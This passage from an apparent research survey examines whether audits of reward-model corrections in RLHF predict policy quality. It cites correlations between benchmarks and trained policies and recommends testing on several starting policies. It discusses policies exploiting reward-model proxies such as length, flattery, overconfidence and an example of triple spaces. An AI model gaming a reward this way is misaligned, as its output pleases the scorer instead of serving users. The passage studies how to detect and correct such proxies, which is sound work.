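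Another twelve works reported higher quality after training or selection but did not track a full list of other features. In one, Tianqi Liu and colleagues (2025) raised a length-adjusted win rate from 33% to 52%, and responses became shorter. They tracked only one surface feature in the policy's responses, length, which was among the features they were trying to correct. The remaining thirteen works did not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

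This standard is strict, and a correction that fails to meet it may still have worked. A gain of 19 points is good evidence that the method helped, as the judge measured it. But the policy may also have become more overconfident, or worse in some way the judge did not detect. No work in the survey measured confidence in the trained policy's responses, although a length penalty is especially likely to affect confidence.

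### How often a good audit misleads

The theorem shows that a correction with perfect audit results can still fail, but not how often this happens. The survey can't establish the frequency either, because most of the surveyed works lack the necessary measurements.

Some studies test a related question, whether reward models that score better on a benchmark also produce better policies. Xueru Wen and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues summarise, trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. Benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. It was therefore informative, but far from enough to settle which reward model would produce the better policy.

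In other studies, benchmark scores were worse predictors of training results. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench2 was negatively correlated with how much training on that model improved the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and reinforcement learning results was 0.37 for the benchmark the study introduced, and 0.03 and 0.14 for the other two.

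*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a reason that may partly explain this. Training applies a reward model only to the policy's own outputs, so its accuracy on very different benchmark responses may be misleading. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found direct signs of such a mismatch. Reward models that came from a different base model than the policy, or had been trained on different kinds of prompts, did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N selection but produced weaker policies in reinforcement learning. This is the closest practical counterpart to the theorem, in which only the starting policy changes.

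When a test uses the same responses as the later decision, audit scores can predict well but guarantee almost nothing. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examined 14 reward models, including a simple length baseline, as each picked the best of 32 answers to questions from five benchmarks. Nearly all of the audit statistics it examined were compatible with the worst possible loss from a bad pick. Yet reward models with higher pairwise accuracy usually made better picks, with a median rank correlation of 0.86.

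All these studies rank whole reward models, whereas the theorem concerns a correction to one model. A correction may be harder to judge from an audit because the developer has fitted it to the audit data. Nobody has yet applied many corrections, trained policies on each corrected reward model and counted how often the audit was wrong.

Fixed responses can also still be used to find a proxy, despite the theorem. If adding triple spaces to existing answers raises their reward, the reward model favours triple spaces in those answers, whatever a policy later does. The theorem limits what this result can show about whether a policy will exploit the proxy or whether removing it will help.

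### Testing a correction on trained policies

Lamparth and colleagues advise anyone who proposes a correction to use both the original and the corrected reward in best-of-N selection or a short training run. Developers should do this with at least two starting policies from different model families, and report changes in length, confidence, flattery and true quality, as well as the spread of the rewards before and after the correction. The measure of true quality should not come from a judge that follows the same instructions as the reward.

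If quality falls, they recommend trying weaker versions of the correction:

r − c × gᵢφᵢ, with c between 0 and 1.

If some value of c improves on the original reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and a weaker correction won't solve the problem.

The compute required depends mainly on the number of training runs. Two rewards, two starting policies and four seeds make 16 runs, and adding three intermediate values of c brings the total to 40. That many runs is practical for a three-billion-parameter model, which Lamparth and colleagues trained on single GPUs, but not for a frontier model. Best-of-N selection needs no training, but it may miss a shift that appears only after longer optimisation.

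Tracking more features also produces more false alarms, which Lamparth and colleagues accept in order to miss fewer shifts. With enough data, tests will detect a real change in some other feature after almost any useful correction. Responses that are 17% shorter will probably contain fewer exclamation marks, and under the strict definition that alone would make a success count as a contaminated one. A developer therefore needs to decide before the test what size and direction of change in each feature would matter.
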